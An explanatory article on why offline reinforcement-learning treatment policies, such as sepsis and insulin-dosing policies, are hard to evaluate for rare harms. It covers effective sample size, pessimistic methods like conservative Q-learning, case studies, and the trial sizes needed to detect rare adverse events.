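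If all 625 patients have the same weight, the result is 625. If one has a weight of 100 and the other 624 have a weight of 1, it drops to about 49.

In practice, the number can be much smaller. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a learned sepsis policy tested on 3,855 intensive-care patients, of whom only 25, on average, had nonzero weight. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for the whole dataset, because doctors have fewer chances to disagree with the policy during a short stay. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

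Two studies from 2026 had very small effective sample sizes. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drugs to prevent clots after a stroke and found an effective sample size of 0.21% of 44,894 patients. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a learned policy had an effective sample size of 1.0 out of 500. One patient carried nearly all the weight, even though the researchers had capped each step's weight ratio at 20.

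The table shows how little samples of these effective sizes could reveal about an event with a true rate of 1 in 1,000. It treats each effective sample size as a number of equally weighted patients, which is an approximation.

| Evaluation | Effective number of patients | Chance of seeing no event | Highest rate compatible with no events |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* | 1 | 99.9% | 95% |
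| Gottesman and colleagues | 25 | 98% | 11% |
| Rhee | 94 | 91% | 3.1% |
| The hospital example | 625 | 54% | 0.48% |

### Why a dangerous policy can look best

Weighted importance sampling divides the weighted sum of outcomes by the sum of the weights. If no patient with nonzero weight died, the estimated survival rate is 100%, whatever the policy's true risk. The unweighted version divides by the total number of records instead, so it is correct on average but very unstable. In the hospital example, each death among the matching patients counts 16 times, so the estimated death rate can be 0, 0.16% or 0.32% but never the true 0.1%. In the sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues, unweighted estimates fell outside the possible range by many orders of magnitude.

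Matching can also select healthier patients. One of the weighted estimates in that study ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, because the only patients who matched it were those doctors had considered well enough to go without them. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same problem with a policy that withholds treatment only from critically ill patients. Doctors almost never do this, so the patients who died get weights near zero and their deaths hardly affect the estimate.

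Comparing many policies makes such errors more likely. Suppose the hospital considers ten policies that each kill 0.3% of patients, and each matches a different set of 625 patients. Each policy has a 15% chance of showing no deaths, but the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is about 81%. If the hospital picks the policy with the best record, it will probably pick one with no recorded deaths, even though that policy also kills 0.3% of patients.

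Predicting outcomes with a model avoids the extreme weights but can be just as optimistic. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as 100 and death as −100, with a discount for longer stays. A policy with no deaths and stays of average length would score about 50, but their model predicted about 70 for the learned policy. A score of 70 would require no deaths and stays less than half the average length. Different estimators can also make the same mistake, so *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends treating agreement between them as a diagnostic check and still examining the assumptions they share.

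### Lower confidence bounds

Instead of the best estimate, a hospital can rank each policy by a lower confidence bound, a value that the policy's true performance probably exceeds. A common approximation is

estimate − 1.64 × (standard deviation of outcomes) / √(effective sample size),

which is meant to lie below the true value 95% of the time.

This formula fails when the rare event is missing from the data. If all 625 matching patients went home on day 5, the standard deviation is zero and the lower bound equals the estimate. The bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the patients, has the same flaw, because resampling survivors never produces a death. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a paper by the developers of a well-known sepsis policy, acknowledges that weighted importance sampling and its bootstrap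 confidence interval may both be biased.

A useful bound has to allow for outcomes that nobody in the sample had. The limit of 0.48% does this because it is calculated from the number of patients, not the variation among them. If the new policy has that death rate and sends survivors home on day 5, as regime A does, its expected value exceeds regime B's only if death is less than about 209 times as bad as two extra days in hospital. Assuming a death rate of zero because nobody in the sample died would favour the new policy however bad death is.

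This caution can lead to choosing the worse policy. At the true death rate of 0.1%, the break-even ratio is 1,000. If clinicians consider death 500 times as bad as two extra days, the new policy is better, but the lower bound favours regime B.

Bounds that assume only that outcomes fall within a known range are much wider. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound of this kind, gives a margin of about 4.9% of the range for 625 patients. If death is worth −20 and going home on day 5 is worth 1, the margin is about 1.03 points, roughly 20 times the value of two days in hospital.

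### Penalising poorly covered treatments

Pessimism applies the same idea while an algorithm learns a policy. Ordinary Q-learning picks the treatment with the highest predicted outcome, so it tends to pick treatments whose outcomes it has overestimated. These overestimates are largest for treatments that few similar patients received.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *POLAR*, subtract a penalty for uncertainty. Their algorithm first estimates from the records how each treatment changes a patient's condition. For every history h and treatment a, it then calculates Γ(h, a), an upper limit on how far the estimated probabilities of the patient's next state could be from the true ones. The adjusted reward is

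estimated reward − c · Γ(h, a),

where c sets the degree of pessimism. The algorithm improves the policy step by step using these adjusted rewards. It doesn't need positivity for every treatment, because treatments with poor coverage simply receive large penalties.

For example, let the penalty be c/√n, where n is the number of similar patients who received the treatment. Suppose 2,500 patients received a standard drug and had an average outcome of 0.80, while 25 received a newer drug and averaged 0.90. With c = 1, the penalties are 0.02 and 0.20, so the standard drug scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.70. With c = 0.5, the newer drug scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.79.

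The choice of c can therefore decide which treatment patients get. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022) uses Bayesian methods to choose the degree of pessimism, but these take a lot of computation, and its theory doesn't cover errors in the form of the model.

Choosing the policy with the best lower bound also has a theoretical advantage. Let V(d) be the true value of policy d, L(d) its lower bound, d\* the best policy and d̂ the chosen one. If all the bounds hold,

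V(d̂) ≥ L(d̂) ≥ L(d\*).

The first inequality holds because L is a lower bound, and the second because d̂ has the highest lower bound. The chosen policy therefore falls short of the best by at most V(d\*) − L(d\*), which depends only on how well the records cover the best policy. A hospital that instead chose the policy with the highest estimated value would also be exposed to errors in its estimates for every bad policy it considered.

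### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning changes the predicted values directly. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the usual prediction error, so that the algorithm minimises

α · (average predicted value of the policy's treatments − average predicted value of the doctors' treatments) + ½ · (average squared prediction error).

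The added penalty lowers the predicted values of treatments that the policy favours but doctors rarely used. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that minimising the prediction error limits how much the penalty can change the values of recorded treatments, so it mostly affects the others.

With a single decision and unlimited data, the adjusted value has an exact form:

adjusted value = true value − α · (policy's probability of the treatment / doctors' probability − 1).

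Suppose doctors prescribe an anticoagulant to 10% of a group of similar patients. As in the earlier example, prescribing it is worth 0.98 and withholding it 0.95. For a policy that always prescribes the drug, the ratio of probabilities is 10, so the penalty is 9α. With α = 0.01, the policy appears to be worth 0.89. A policy that never prescribes the drug has a penalty of about 0.001 and appears to be worth 0.949. The algorithm therefore withholds the drug, although prescribing it would save three more patients in every hundred.

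Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the average adjusted value of the policy's own choices is a lower bound on the policy's true value. The bound doesn't hold for each treatment separately. For example, when the algorithm evaluates the policy of always prescribing, it raises the estimated value of withholding the drug by α. The penalties add up over several decisions.

The penalty depends on the share of patients who received a treatment, not on how many did. If α stays the same, a drug that 10% of patients received gets the same penalty whether the records contain 100 patients or a million. Kumar and colleagues note that larger datasets need a smaller α, which the analyst has to set.

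In tests on robot control and other simulated tasks, conservative Q-learning often achieved two to five times the reward of earlier methods. Researchers could check those policies by running them in simulation, but a hospital with only old records can't test a policy this way.

### Three separate unknowns

A hospital can be pessimistic about the effects of treatment, the severity of outcomes, and the rates of events that its records don't contain. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* combines the first two in a single formula, which seeks the policy with the highest value under the worst combination of treatment effects and reward function that still fits the data.

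This works for severity only if the data limit how bad death could be. Comparisons without a reversal don't, so the worst value of death compatible with them is minus infinity, and any policy with a risk of death ranks below regime B. Standard gambles can give a finite range for this value.

A common way to measure uncertainty is to train several models on resampled records and see how much their predictions differ. This can fail for events that are absent from the records. If no patient had a fatal bleed, all the models may predict a risk close to zero, and the penalty for uncertainty will then be close to zero too. The hospital therefore has to add an upper limit on the risk based on the number of patients, such as the 0.48% above.

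Suppose the hospital estimates that a new policy saves two days per patient compared with regime B and, based on reports from elsewhere, causes death in 0.1% of patients. It also estimates that death is 150 times as bad as two days in hospital. The table shows the policy's net benefit per patient, counting two days saved as 1, when the hospital replaces these estimates with pessimistic ones.

| Pessimistic about | Days saved | Death rate | Severity of death | Net benefit |
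|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0.1% | 150 | 0.85 |
| Treatment effect | 1 | 0.1% | 150 | 0.35 |
| Severity | 2 | 0.1% | 300 | 0.70 |
| Unrecorded deaths | 2 | 0.48% | 150 | 0.28 |
| All three | 1 | 0.48% | 300 | −0.93 |

The new policy is better than regime B under any one of the three pessimistic assumptions, but worse under all three together. If the errors are independent, all three assumptions are unlikely to be right at once, so combining them is much more cautious than using any one. A hospital should report the result under each assumption separately, because the uncertainties call for different evidence. More records would reduce the uncertainty about the effect and the death rate, and asking clinicians more questions would reduce the uncertainty about severity.

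### Sim-OPRL

Sim-OPRL, the algorithm in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, uses optimistic reward estimates to choose which trajectories clinicians compare, because informative questions need to explore some uncertain outcomes. Since it learns from fixed records, it also uses pessimistic estimates of treatment effects that the records don't cover well.

The algorithm first trains five models of how patients respond to treatment, each on a different resample of the records. It also maintains five reward models. For each reward model, it finds the best policy after subtracting a penalty wherever the patient models disagree. It then simulates trajectories from these policies and selects a pair whose ranking the reward models disagree about most. After each batch of answers, it refits the reward models. The final policy maximises

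predicted reward − λ_R · (disagreement about reward) − λ_T · (disagreement about treatment effects),

where the user chooses λ_R and λ_T.

Simulated pairs can be more informative than recorded ones. In a small artificial problem with three decisions, every recorded trajectory passed through a harmful state, so comparing them revealed little about that state. Sim-OPRL could compare a simulated path through the state with one that avoided it, and needed about 4 comparisons instead of 30. Removing pessimism from the final policy worsened its performance.

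The largest medical test used a sepsis simulator with 1,440 patient states and three treatments that could each be on or off. The algorithm had 10,000 recorded courses of 20 steps each, produced by a near-optimal policy.

| Method | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| Choosing the most uncertain recorded pairs | 642 ± 72 |
| Sim-OPRL | 225 ± 46 |
| Trying policies in the simulator itself | 75 ± 11 |

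These are averages over six runs with 95% confidence intervals. The last method had an unfair advantage because it could try treatments on new simulated patients.

The results show that careful selection can save clinicians a lot of work, but they provide little evidence about rare deaths. The answers came from the simulator's reward, which was +1 for survival and −1 for death, so no clinician had to judge how bad death was. The target was also loose, since a policy only had to come within 20 points of the best on a 100-point scale. If that scale ran from every patient dying to every patient surviving, a policy could meet the target with 20 more deaths per 100 patients than the best policy.

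More comparisons can't reduce the shortfall caused by poor records. If that shortfall is ε_T and the hospital will accept a total shortfall of ε, the number of comparisons required by the theoretical guarantee grows in proportion to 1/(ε − ε_T)². With ε at 0.05, raising ε_T from 0.01 to 0.04 requires 16 times as many comparisons.

If a rare event such as a fatal bleed never appears in the records, the patient models are unlikely to simulate one for clinicians to compare with other outcomes. Pessimism also steers the simulations away from treatments with few records, where unknown harms are most likely. The hospital would have to write some trajectories with fatal bleeds itself.

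### Extrapolating beyond the recorded events

Extreme-value methods estimate the risk of very severe events from the pattern of less severe ones. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, use an approach called peaks over threshold. They choose a high threshold t, collect all the losses above it, and fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which those losses exceed t. For a large class of distributions, this curve becomes accurate as t rises. The probability of a loss X greater than x is then approximately

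P(X > x) = P(X > t) · [1 + ξ(x − t)/σ]^(−1/ξ),

where σ measures the spread of the excesses and ξ determines how slowly large losses become rarer.

This estimate has the advantage of using more data. Of 2,000 simulated courses, only four are in the worst 0.2%, but 100 are in the worst 5%. When Davar and colleagues estimated the conditional value at risk this way, their algorithm found good policies faster than one that averaged only the four worst losses. The improvement was largest when extreme losses were most common.

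Those simulations used losses that followed the Pareto distribution exactly. In a second test, on protecting a bank against losses from a financial option, neither algorithm converged to the true optimum, though the extreme-value method came closer. Both tests were non-medical and used policies with a single adjustable number.

Suppose 5% of patients lose more than 500 ml of blood, and σ is 200 ml. Under the formula, the chance of losing more than two litres is 0.05% if ξ is 0.2, 0.16% if ξ is 0.4, and 0.29% if ξ is 0.6. With 625 matching courses, the hospital would have to estimate ξ from only about 31 patients above the threshold, so it might not be able to tell these values apart.

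Death poses a more basic difficulty because it either happens or doesn't. Under regime A, patients go home on day 5 or die, so there are no intermediate outcomes to extrapolate from. The method could help with a continuous measurement such as blood loss or a clotting test, but the hospital would still need to know how that measurement relates to death. Even a good model of blood loss would miss the danger of a small brain bleed, which can kill a patient who loses very little blood.

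### Objections to pessimism

The most serious objection to pessimism is that it can preserve the mistakes in current practice. If doctors wrongly withhold an anticoagulant from 98% of older patients, conservative Q-learning subtracts 49α from the value of always prescribing it. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that this kind of penalty grows with the distance between the new policy and recorded behaviour. In its tests on two simulated robots, conservative Q-learning did worse as random actions replaced more of the expert ones in the data.

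Gottesman and colleagues defend caution by arguing that researchers can't evaluate what nobody has tried. They suggest using records to find out which existing practices work best, not to discover new ones. This argument is convincing for treatments with hardly any records, and a hospital needs a trial to evaluate one that doctors never use. It is less convincing for treatments that are merely uncommon. A treatment given to 2% of 100,000 older patients has records from 2,000 people, enough to learn a good deal about common outcomes. Unlike a fixed α, a penalty that shrinks as the number of patients grows, like the one in *POLAR*, adjusts for this larger number of records.

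Pessimism about uncertainty is also different from aversion to risk. If a million patients had received regime A and 1% had died, its death rate would be known almost exactly, and the lower bound on its value would be nearly the same as its expected value. Regime A would then rank above regime B whenever u was above −4, just as it does without pessimism. A hospital that wants to give rare deaths extra weight needs a criterion that does so, such as conditional value at risk. Conversely, pessimism can rule out a harmless treatment only because few patients have received it.

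A lower bound on average value may also be of little use for judging how many patients die. Suppose death is worth 0 and going home on day 5 is worth 1. If a policy's average is guaranteed to be at least 0.94, 6% of patients could die and the rest go home on day 5, or everyone could survive and go home slightly after day 7. The guarantees for conservative Q-learning, and for the algorithm in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, are about averages of this kind. A hospital can calculate a separate upper bound on the death rate. *Policy learning under constraint* also keeps the adverse event separate from the main outcome, but for a single choice between two treatments.

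Pessimism about coverage also does not correct for confounding or a poorly fitted model. Rhee trained a policy for stroke patients with conservative Q-learning and evaluated it with a separate model of its outcomes. The reward was based on disability after three months, with a penalty for early deterioration. The policy appeared better than the doctors' choices by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), or about 6% of a one-point change on a seven-level disability scale. After Rhee subtracted the disability and deterioration predicted by each patient's condition on admission, the advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant.

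Subtracting a term that depends only on the patient's condition on admission changes every policy's value by the same amount, so a real advantage should have remained. The advantage disappeared, which suggests that the original estimate reflected how ill the patients were. The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of this subtraction, because the adjusted reward also left out an extra penalty for death and a bonus for excellent recovery. Still, the result depended on how the researchers defined the reward, despite a conservative algorithm and a very small p-value.

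### Imitating common choices and changing them selectively

Another cautious approach starts from what doctors already do. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025) use decision trees to group patients by the treatments doctors tend to choose for them. The simplest policy gives each patient the most common treatment in their group. A looser version chooses among the k most common treatments in proportion to how often doctors used them. A third picks whichever of those k treatments had the best average outcome in the group.

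They tested these policies on sepsis records, with about 2,300 patients in each test set. The table shows their estimates, averaged over 50 splits of the data and converted to death rates.

| Policy | Estimated death rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual choices | 14.2% | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 13.0% | 64 |
| Three most common treatments, in doctors' proportions | 12.5% | 629 |
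| Best outcome among the three most common | 7.4% | 7 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 16.4% | 6.5 |
| Random treatment | 1.1% | 1.6 |

Random treatment had the best estimated performance, but the least evidence supported that estimate. Despite penalizing unusual treatments, conservative Q-learning also produced a policy that matched the treatment of almost no patients. Allowing only the three most common treatments gave an effective sample size close to the 625 in the hospital example, which is enough to rule out an event rate above about 0.5% if no events occurred.

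In a second test, on rheumatoid arthritis, choosing the most common treatment gave better estimated disease control than current practice, with an effective sample size of 406 out of 779. The learned policies had effective sample sizes between 3 and 7.

Imitation is therefore much easier to evaluate, but its apparent improvements may not be real. Doctors may choose uncommon treatments for unusually difficult patients. A policy that excludes those treatments also excludes those patients from its evaluation, which makes it look better even if the treatments were right. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded factors could bias their estimates, particularly for policies that select treatments by outcome. Selecting by outcome also made the policies hard to evaluate, because it cut the effective sample size from 629 to 7 when k was 3.

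Clinicians' preferences can guide changes to a policy learned by imitation. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) presents BRIDGE, an algorithm that first imitates experts and then defines a set of policies close to the imitation. It tries pairs of policies from this set and uses preferences between the resulting trajectories to choose among the policies. The size of the set shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of expert trajectories. In simulated control tasks, BRIDGE did better than both imitation alone and preference learning without demonstrations.

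The theory assumes that the demonstrations come from an optimal expert. If doctors share a mistake, more records of it will shrink the set of policies around the mistake and may exclude the better policy. BRIDGE must also try new policies on patients to obtain its comparisons. Rare conditions weaken its guarantee, because one part of the bound is proportional to 1/√(nγ), where γ is the probability of the rarest situation the experts encounter. For the same n, that part is ten times as large when γ is 1 in 1,000 as when it is 1 in 10.

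## How learned treatment policies have been tested

Researchers can test a learned policy on simulated patients, test it on old records, ask clinicians to review its advice, use it at the bedside, or run a randomised trial. These tests are listed roughly from weakest to strongest evidence about how the policy would affect patients. But the stronger tests have been much smaller, so they are less able to detect rare severe outcomes. A retrospective study of septic shock evaluated its policy on more than 10,000 patients, while a randomised trial of computer-recommended insulin doses had 149.

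### Simulated patients

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) turns intensive-care records into simulated patients with sepsis. For each of 770 patients, a model combining a neural network with simple physiological equations learns how six measurements respond to treatment. Policies can also choose how long to wait before the next decision, which most medical simulators don't allow. The reward is a smoothed SOFA score with a penalty for using vasopressors. The benchmark separately records the share of time that lactate stays below a safety limit of 4 mmol/L.

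The main test used 70 of these patients to compare policies trained on a simulation of the same patient, on ten similar patients, and on 100 mixed patients.

| Policy trained on | SOFA, fixed timing | SOFA, flexible timing | Safe time, fixed timing | Safe time, flexible timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same patient | 6.41 | 6.20 | 97.5% | 96.0% |
| Ten similar patients | 7.23 | 7.16 | 91.5% | 88.4% |
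| 100 mixed patients | 7.96 | 7.45 | 89.2% | 89.4% |

Flexible timing improved the average SOFA score in every row but reduced safe time in two of the three. These differences are small compared with the variation between patients. The result in the first row also could not be achieved in practice, because the model it needs before treatment begins must be fitted to data from the patient's whole stay.

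With fixed timing, the policy trained on mixed patients had an average safe time of 89.2%, but the standard deviation was 29.5 points. This is close to the maximum possible with that average, about 31 points, which would occur if every patient were either always safe or never safe. So roughly seven of the 70 patients probably spent nearly the whole time above the lactate limit.

Even so, the benchmark can't reveal a rare bleed, even with a million simulated patients. Its random variation follows a normal distribution around the predicted measurements, and nothing in the model produces a sudden catastrophe. Simulated tests of preference learning have a further gap because a computer supplied the preferences in experiments such as the one with Sim-OPRL.

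### The AI Clinician

Early retrospective studies used survival as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (2020) describes a sepsis policy whose developers plotted mortality against the difference between the doses it recommended and the doses doctors gave. Mortality was lowest where the two agreed. This pattern may only reflect how ill the patients were, as in the similar analysis by Tan and colleagues.

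The AI Clinician, published in 2018, is the best-known policy of this kind. Every four hours it recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor doses. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt it from the developers' code, using data from 20,090 intensive-care stays. The algorithm sorts patients' conditions into 750 groups and learns how patients move between them after each treatment. The reward is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

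This reward gives no weight to harms short of death, so there is no need to decide how bad those harms are relative to death. A patient who survives but needs dialysis for life scores the same as one who recovers fully.

The developers used weighted importance sampling to compare the policy with doctors' actual treatment, and concluded that the policy's choices were better on average. But Ji and colleagues point out that this kind of evaluation had the problem Gottesman and colleagues described, since it also gave a high value to never using either treatment.

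The AI Clinician also relied too heavily on small samples. It excluded treatments that doctors had used fewer than five times in a group, but did not otherwise adjust for sample size. In one group, all six patients who received the recommended treatment survived. Of the 161 who received the most common treatment, 13 died, or 8%. If the recommended treatment had the same 8% death rate, there would still be a 60% chance of all six patients surviving. With 95% confidence, their survival rules out only death rates above 39%.

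Ji and colleagues found similar cases when they looked at the 100 groups in which doctors had used the recommended treatment least often. Doctors had used it an average of 6.4 times per group, compared with 154.5 for the most common treatment. The most common treatment included no vasopressors in 99 of these groups, yet the policy recommended them in 87, often at high doses. The groups accounted for 26% of the recorded treatment steps. Although death was common in these records, there was still too little data to evaluate many of the recommendations.

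### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examined the narrower decision of when to start vasopressin. Patients with septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add vasopressin as a second drug to raise blood pressure. The researchers used data from 3,608 patients in California to develop a learned rule for deciding each hour whether to start vasopressin. They evaluated it on 10,217 patients from three other datasets, of whom 4,147 died in hospital.

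According to The Bottom Line's critical appraisal of the study, *OVISS* (2025), the reward subtracts 20 points for death and adds 1 for each hour of survival, 3 for a fall in the SOFA score over the next six hours, and 1 each for improvements in lactate, blood pressure and norepinephrine dose. The appraisal points out that, ignoring the points for improvement, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores 24, the same as one who dies there after 44 hours. With the study's discount of 1% per hour, the patient who dies scores slightly higher, at 22.8 against 21.4.

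The points given for a lower SOFA score could also distort the goal. If the algorithm checks every hour whether the score will be lower six hours later, it counts a single lasting fall six times and awards 18 points, nearly as many as it deducts for a death.

Following the rule would have meant starting vasopressin in 87% of the evaluation patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. When the rule and the doctors both called for vasopressin, the starting hour matched in only 14% of cases. Weighted importance sampling gave the rule a higher expected reward. In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, care that matched the rule was associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

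Kalimouttou and colleagues measured how easily a hidden factor could explain this result with an E-value, which is

E = RR + √(RR · (RR − 1)),

where RR is the risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. An odds ratio of 0.81 gives an RR of 1.11 and an E-value of 1.46. A hidden factor would therefore need to be associated with both matching the rule and dying by a risk ratio of at least 1.46 to explain the whole result. Applying the formula to the upper confidence limit of 0.91 gives only 1.27, so a weaker factor could make the result statistically insignificant. The source of the infection and the time when doctors brought it under control were both missing from the data, and either could plausibly be that strong.

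The result also depended on design choices. It was no longer significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, weighted the parts of the reward equally, or discounted later rewards more heavily. However, two tests for false associations found none.

Pooled randomised trials cited in *ABC'S of AI* (2026) give a reason for caution, because vasopressin and similar drugs had a risk ratio for death of 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04. Those trials didn't test this rule, and better timing might produce a larger benefit. But The Bottom Line notes that the algorithm was not penalised for choosing treatments that doctors had never used in similar patients. An intensive-care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* (2025) said the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions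 better than clinicians do.

The study had plenty of data on overall mortality, with more than 4,000 deaths, but was much less suited to finding rare harms from vasopressin itself, such as loss of blood supply to the fingers or bowel. Its reward had no term for these harms, and its secondary outcomes were mechanical ventilation and kidney replacement therapy. Long intervals between decisions can also hide such events. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026) acknowledges that its 24-hour steps may miss brief adverse events and describes its steroid policy as hypothesis-generating.

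### Clinicians examine surprising recommendations

Ji and colleagues applied trajectory inspection, a method for finding mistakes in individual cases, to the AI Clinician. They selected patients for whom the policy recommended unusually aggressive treatment or predicted a surprisingly good outcome. For each patient, they simulated five courses of care under the policy and compared them with the real medical record.

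For one patient who was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, the policy recommended 848 ml of fluid and a vasopressor. Doctors most often gave patients in her group 30 ml and no vasopressor. Her scans had already shown signs of fluid in the lungs, which the recommended treatment could have made worse. In reality, she went home five days after the operation.

Another patient had collapsed because of advanced lung cancer, which fluids and vasopressors couldn't cure, and he later died. All five simulations predicted that he would be alive after 90 days, and two predicted that his stay would end within four hours.

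These cases led to two faults in the design:

- The data stopped after 20 four-hour steps, and the processing then attached each patient's 90-day outcome as if the stay had ended there. Many of these patients were still in intensive care. The model therefore learned that even a very ill patient might leave at any moment.
- Of the simulated patients who left intensive care and survived, 52.8% left while still receiving vasopressors, compared with 4.9% in the records. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs first. The four-hour steps may have contributed, because the model saw only the highest dose in each step and not whether the drug had since been stopped.

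The second patient's case also showed a problem with rewarding survival. His family and doctors eventually chose comfort over further aggressive treatment, but the policy would have kept recommending treatment aimed at survival. Komorowski, who led the work on the AI Clinician, now argues with Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, that treating every death as a failure biases models towards more aggressive care. Clinicians who compare whole trajectories could rank a peaceful death above a prolonged one, which isn't possible with a survival reward.

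Inspection takes little effort, and it has revealed serious faults that a single estimate of the policy's value had hidden. However, it can't measure how often a policy causes harm, because the researchers chose cases that looked suspicious. It also catches only advice that looks wrong, so a reviewer would have no reason to question a sensible-looking anticoagulant prescription that kills one patient in a hundred.

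### Insulin dosing at the bedside

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested a learned policy, RL-DITR, in a hospital. RL-DITR recommends insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. It learned from data on 12,981 patients, partly by imitating doctors' doses and partly by maximising a reward for good blood glucose.

The main danger is severe hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so low that the patient may lose consciousness or die. The reward gives −1 to every reading below 3.9 mmol/L, so a reading of 3.8 counts the same as one of 1.5. The printed formula for higher readings appears to have a misplaced bracket, but its standard form gives the best score at about 6.2 mmol/L and −1 above about 12.1. The reward therefore penalises a life-threatening low no more than a moderately high reading, and less than two slightly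 low readings.

The researchers began with blinded reviews. In 40 patients, the system's doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. In another 40 cases, experts compared the system's plan with the treating doctor's and preferred the system's 64% of the time. The researchers used these preferences to evaluate the policy, not to train it, and the experts compared dosing plans rather than completed courses of care.

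Next, endocrinologists used the system with 20 patients. At a second review at least two weeks after the first, they adopted 77.5% of its plans.

The final test was a trial with 16 hospital patients. Over five days, their average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, which met the trial's goal. But the patients were in hospital to improve their glucose control, ate standard meals and had doctors checking every dose. The sample-size calculation appears to be based on an expectation that doctors' own adjustments would lower glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, the same fall that the trial observed. Because the trial had no control group, it can't show how much the system contributed.

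None of the trial's 16 patients had severe hypoglycaemia, but with so few patients, this rules out only rates above 17%. The time spent below 3.9 mmol/L barely changed, from 1.2% on the first day to 1.3% on the last. Doctors rejected about 10% of the system's recommendations, which could have been the most dangerous ones, so the trial tested the system under supervision.

### Randomised trials

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, ran a randomised trial of a similar system at three Chinese hospitals. They assigned 75 patients to doses recommended by the system and 74 to doses chosen by senior endocrinologists, for five days. The paper describes the system as using machine learning but doesn't mention reinforcement learning, so the trial is only indirect evidence about learned treatment policies.

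Patients in the system's group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% in the doctors' group. The difference was 2.7 percentage points (confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0), which met the trial's goal of showing that the system was no more than 6 points worse. This is good evidence that the system's average results over a few days were comparable to those of experienced specialists.

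No patient in either group had a glucose reading below 2.2 mmol/L, the trial's threshold for severe hypoglycaemia. But if the system caused severe hypoglycaemia in 1% of patients, a group of 75 would have no cases 47% of the time, and at 1.5% it would have none 32% of the time. The trial was sized to compare time in the target range and was too small to compare rare events.

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven randomised trials published between 2020 and 2025, including this one. None found an increase in severe hypoglycaemia. The reviewers call the systems safe but stress that the trials were short and small, one with only six participants. The systems ranged from dose calculators to automatic insulin pumps, so the trials can't simply be treated as one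 large trial.

Reinforcement learning has also been tested in larger trials, though with much less at stake. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a system that promotes physical activity.

None of these trials tested a policy learned from clinicians' preferences, and general searches of the trial literature found no others that did, though a more targeted search might. Tan and colleagues derived rewards for sepsis treatment from discharge summaries. These rewards come closer to clinicians' judgments of whole courses of care, but only retrospective evidence supports them.

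### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose a severe event affects 1% of patients under usual care and 1.5% under a learned policy. For a trial with two equal arms, a standard formula for the number of patients in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.015, the trial needs about 7,750 patients per arm, or 15,500 in total, which is about 100 times the size of the insulin trial by Ying and colleagues. A 90% chance of detection requires about 10,400 patients per arm.

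| Rate under the policy, if usual care has 1% | Patients needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 12% | 75 |
| 5% | 280 |
| 3% | 770 |
| 2% | 2,300 |
| 1.5% | 7,750 |

A trial with 75 patients per arm could therefore reliably detect a twelvefold increase but would probably miss a doubling or tripling. Detecting the same relative increase in an event ten times rarer takes about ten times as many patients. For example, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.15% takes about 78,000 patients per arm.

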